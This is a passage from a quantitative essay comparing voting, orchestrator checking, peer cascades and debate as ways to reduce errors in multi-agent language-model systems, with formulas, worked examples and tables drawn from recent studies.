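The common share is therefore the assumption that matters most, and 0.2 may be too low. Li and Hai use a model in which a hidden factor makes some questions harder for every agent, without necessarily making them all wrong. Among open models from different families, the correlation in this hidden factor averaged about 0.6. At that value, agents that are each wrong 10% of the time have errors with an ordinary correlation of about 0.32, somewhat below what Kohli measured in the panel of nine judges. A majority of five would be wrong about 6.5% of the time. For an unlimited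 number of agents, the model gives

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.1)}{\sqrt{0.6}}\right) \approx 0.049,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Even a huge panel would still make about half as many errors as one agent. Repeated answers from the same model had a median hidden correlation of 1.00, so a vote among copies would hardly help at all.

### An orchestrator that checks a divided job

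An orchestrator usually gives each worker a different part of the job. Suppose the battery report has five chapters, each wrong with probability 0.1 independently of the others, and one wrong chapter spoils the report. Without a check, 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of reports fail. If the orchestrator catches and corrects 80% of the errors, the probability that a chapter is wrong falls to 0.02, and 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of reports fail.

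A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, dated July 2026, gives the general formula. With *n* workers, error probability *p* and catch rate *d*, the job fails with probability

$$1-\bigl[1-p(1-d)\bigr]^n.$$

When errors are rare, the check reduces failures by a factor of 1/(1 − *d*), which is 5 for a catch rate of 80%. At an error rate of 10%, the factor is about 4.3.

The theorem assumes that the workers' errors are independent and that the orchestrator catches the same share of errors in every part. It also has no term for the orchestrator's own mistakes, so adding an orchestrator can never do harm. To include them, let *f* be the probability that the orchestrator ruins a job that would otherwise have succeeded, for instance with a mistaken plan or a bad edit. The probability of failure becomes

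$$1-(1-f)\bigl[1-p(1-d)\bigr]^n.$$

If the orchestrator ruins 5% of jobs, 14% of reports fail. It does more harm than good only if *f* exceeds the break-even rate

$$f^* = 1-\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p(1-d)}\right)^n,$$

which is about 35% here. An orchestrator can be quite unreliable and still be worth having, but only because these workers leave it so much to correct. The table gives the break-even rate for other jobs, with a catch rate of 80% throughout.

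| Error rate per part | One part | Five parts | Ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 19% | 34% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 35% | 57% |

When workers get 1% of chapters wrong, an orchestrator that ruins 5% of jobs raises the share of failed reports from 4.9% to 5.9%. As workers improve, the orchestrator has to improve too, or the company should stop letting it edit their work. The experiments with planted faults don't give a value for *f*, so a company has to measure it for its own system.

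### Catching an error and repairing it

A catch rate of 80% may be too high. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one language model passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right answers when checking mathematics problems. An orchestrator that corrected 66% of errors and ruined 5% of jobs would deliver a bad report 20% of the time.

Rejecting a good chapter also has a cost, because the orchestrator then sends it back for repair and the repair may spoil it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model this with two rates. Let *r* be the chance that a repair fixes a wrong result and *s* the chance that it spoils a right one. (The paper calls them α and β.) If every result goes through repair, the share of right results rises only while it is below

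$$\frac{r}{r+s}.$$

If 90% of chapters are already right, repairing all of them helps only if *r* is more than nine times *s*. A check lowers this threshold because it sends back a larger share of the wrong chapters than of the right ones. With the error rates from *Checking the Checkers*, *r* only has to be more than about 2.2 times *s*.

Real repairs don't always meet even that standard. In the trajectories Wu and colleagues measured, *s* reached about 0.94. In a stress test on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher under a rule that stopped repairing when further repair was likely to do harm than under five fixed rounds of repair.

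### Errors the orchestrator shares with its workers

An orchestrator is unlikely to correct a claim that it would have made itself. Suppose it misses the 60% of errors that it shares with its workers and catches 80% of the others. It then catches only 32% overall, and each chapter is wrong 6.8% of the time. If it still ruins 5% of jobs, the share of failed reports is

$$1-0.95\times 0.932^5 \approx 33\%,$$

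compared with 14% if it could see all the errors. The break-even rate falls from 35% to 16%. Doubling the orchestrator's own fault rate from 5% to 10% would have done much less damage, raising failures from 14% to 19%. The benefit of an orchestrator therefore depends most on whether it can see its workers' errors.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for such a blind spot. The study compared 37 open models as solvers and checkers on nine kinds of task. Better solvers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or from another model in their family. Checking across families brought the largest gains. Part of the reason may be that some models already check their own work while solving a problem, as Qwen3 models did in 96% of their outputs, so a second check has less to find. The models are now old, and the figure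 of 60% remains an assumption, but the result favours using an orchestrator from a different family than its workers.

The 33% figure also depends on the theorem's assumption that errors occur independently in each chapter. Suppose instead that the shared errors come from one misconception, which spoils all five chapters on 6% of jobs and which the orchestrator never notices. Each chapter also has a separate 4% chance of containing one of the remaining errors, and the orchestrator catches 80% of those. Only 14% of reports then fail, because the wrong chapters are concentrated in fewer reports.

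### Peers who copy earlier answers

Agents that read one another's answers can lose most of the benefit of having several votes. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this happens even among rational people. An *informational cascade* occurs when a person's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to follow them regardless of the person's own information.

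Suppose five agents take turns answering a question with two possible answers. Each agent's research points to the right answer 90% of the time, and each agent sees the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. The first agent answers according to its research. If the second agent's research agrees, it gives the same answer. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced and the agent tosses a coin. If the first two answers match, the third agent's research can't outweigh them, so it copies them. Its answer adds no information, so the last two agents copy too.

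The first two answers are both wrong if both agents' research is wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), or if only the first agent's is and the second loses the toss (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045). Together these make 0.055. The first two answers differ with probability 0.09, and the next two agents then start afresh. The majority of all five is wrong with probability

$$0.055 + 0.09\times 0.055 + 0.09^2\times 0.1 \approx 0.061.$$

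That is about seven times the 0.9% for five independent votes. The copying is also hard to notice from the answers. All five agents agree on 91% of questions, and about 6% of these unanimous answers are wrong. If the agents voted independently, about one unanimous answer in 59,000 would be wrong.

The coin toss is the most important assumption. If the second agent always trusts its own research when it conflicts with the first agent's answer, the majority is wrong only 1.5% of the time. If it always defers to the first agent, all the others do too, so the five votes are no more accurate than one, with an error rate of 10%.

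Language models can be strongly influenced by other agents' choices. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents choose from 48 unfamiliar songs, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. Some populations of 720 agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. For all 13 models tested, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. More capable models were generally less susceptible to this influence. Choosing a song has no right answer, so the experiment can't supply an error rate for the calculation.

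The harm arises because agents see earlier answers without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, contrast this case with one in which people also see their predecessors' information. If the five agents pass on their research, the last one can weigh all five findings and is wrong only 0.9% of the time, the same error rate as an independent vote. An orchestrator can also prevent the cascade by collecting every answer before showing any to the other agents.

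In a debate, agents do see one another's reasoning, but Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that this didn't make five agents better than a vote. In their mathematical model, each agent treats its peers' answers as further observations. The agents' average belief in the right answer then stays the same from round to round, since right and wrong answers attract followers in proportion to how common they already are. Their tests on seven sets of questions gave these average scores:

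| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Peer debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Peer debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Central agent combines the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central agent combines the answers, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting performed best with both models, and the central agent did worse than a single agent working alone. However, both models are small and old, and the central agent rewrote the group's answer in every round, which is a different task from checking the parts of a divided job.

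### The same job under each arrangement

The failure rates of 2.4% for voting and 14% for an orchestrator are for different work, so they don't mean that voting is six times as reliable. Voting answers one question five times, while the orchestrator's workers each do a different part of a job once, and the job fails if any part is wrong. A fair comparison has to give both arrangements the same work.

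The table compares hierarchy, peer exchange and voting, using separate groups of five voters or five peers for each part. A fifth of the errors within each group have a common cause, and the peers toss a coin when they are undecided. Each of the two orchestrators ruins 5% of jobs.

| Arrangement | Wrong on one question | Five-part job fails | Agents for the five-part job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker per part, no check | 10% | 41% | 5 |
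| With an orchestrator that can see every kind of error | 6.9% | 14% | 6 |
| With an orchestrator that misses the 60% it shares | 11% | 33% | 6 |
| Five independent votes on each part | 2.4% | 12% | 25 |
| Five peers answering in turn on each part | 6.6% | 29% | 25 |

On the divided job, voting slightly outperforms the better orchestrator but uses about four times as many agents. Voting would lose this lead if the orchestrator ruined fewer than about 2% of jobs instead of 5%. The orchestrator with a blind spot does worse than the peers, and on a single question it does worse than no check.

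Agents can't vote on five differently written chapters, so a company might use an orchestrator for the report and a vote for the few figures that matter most, such as the price of a battery.
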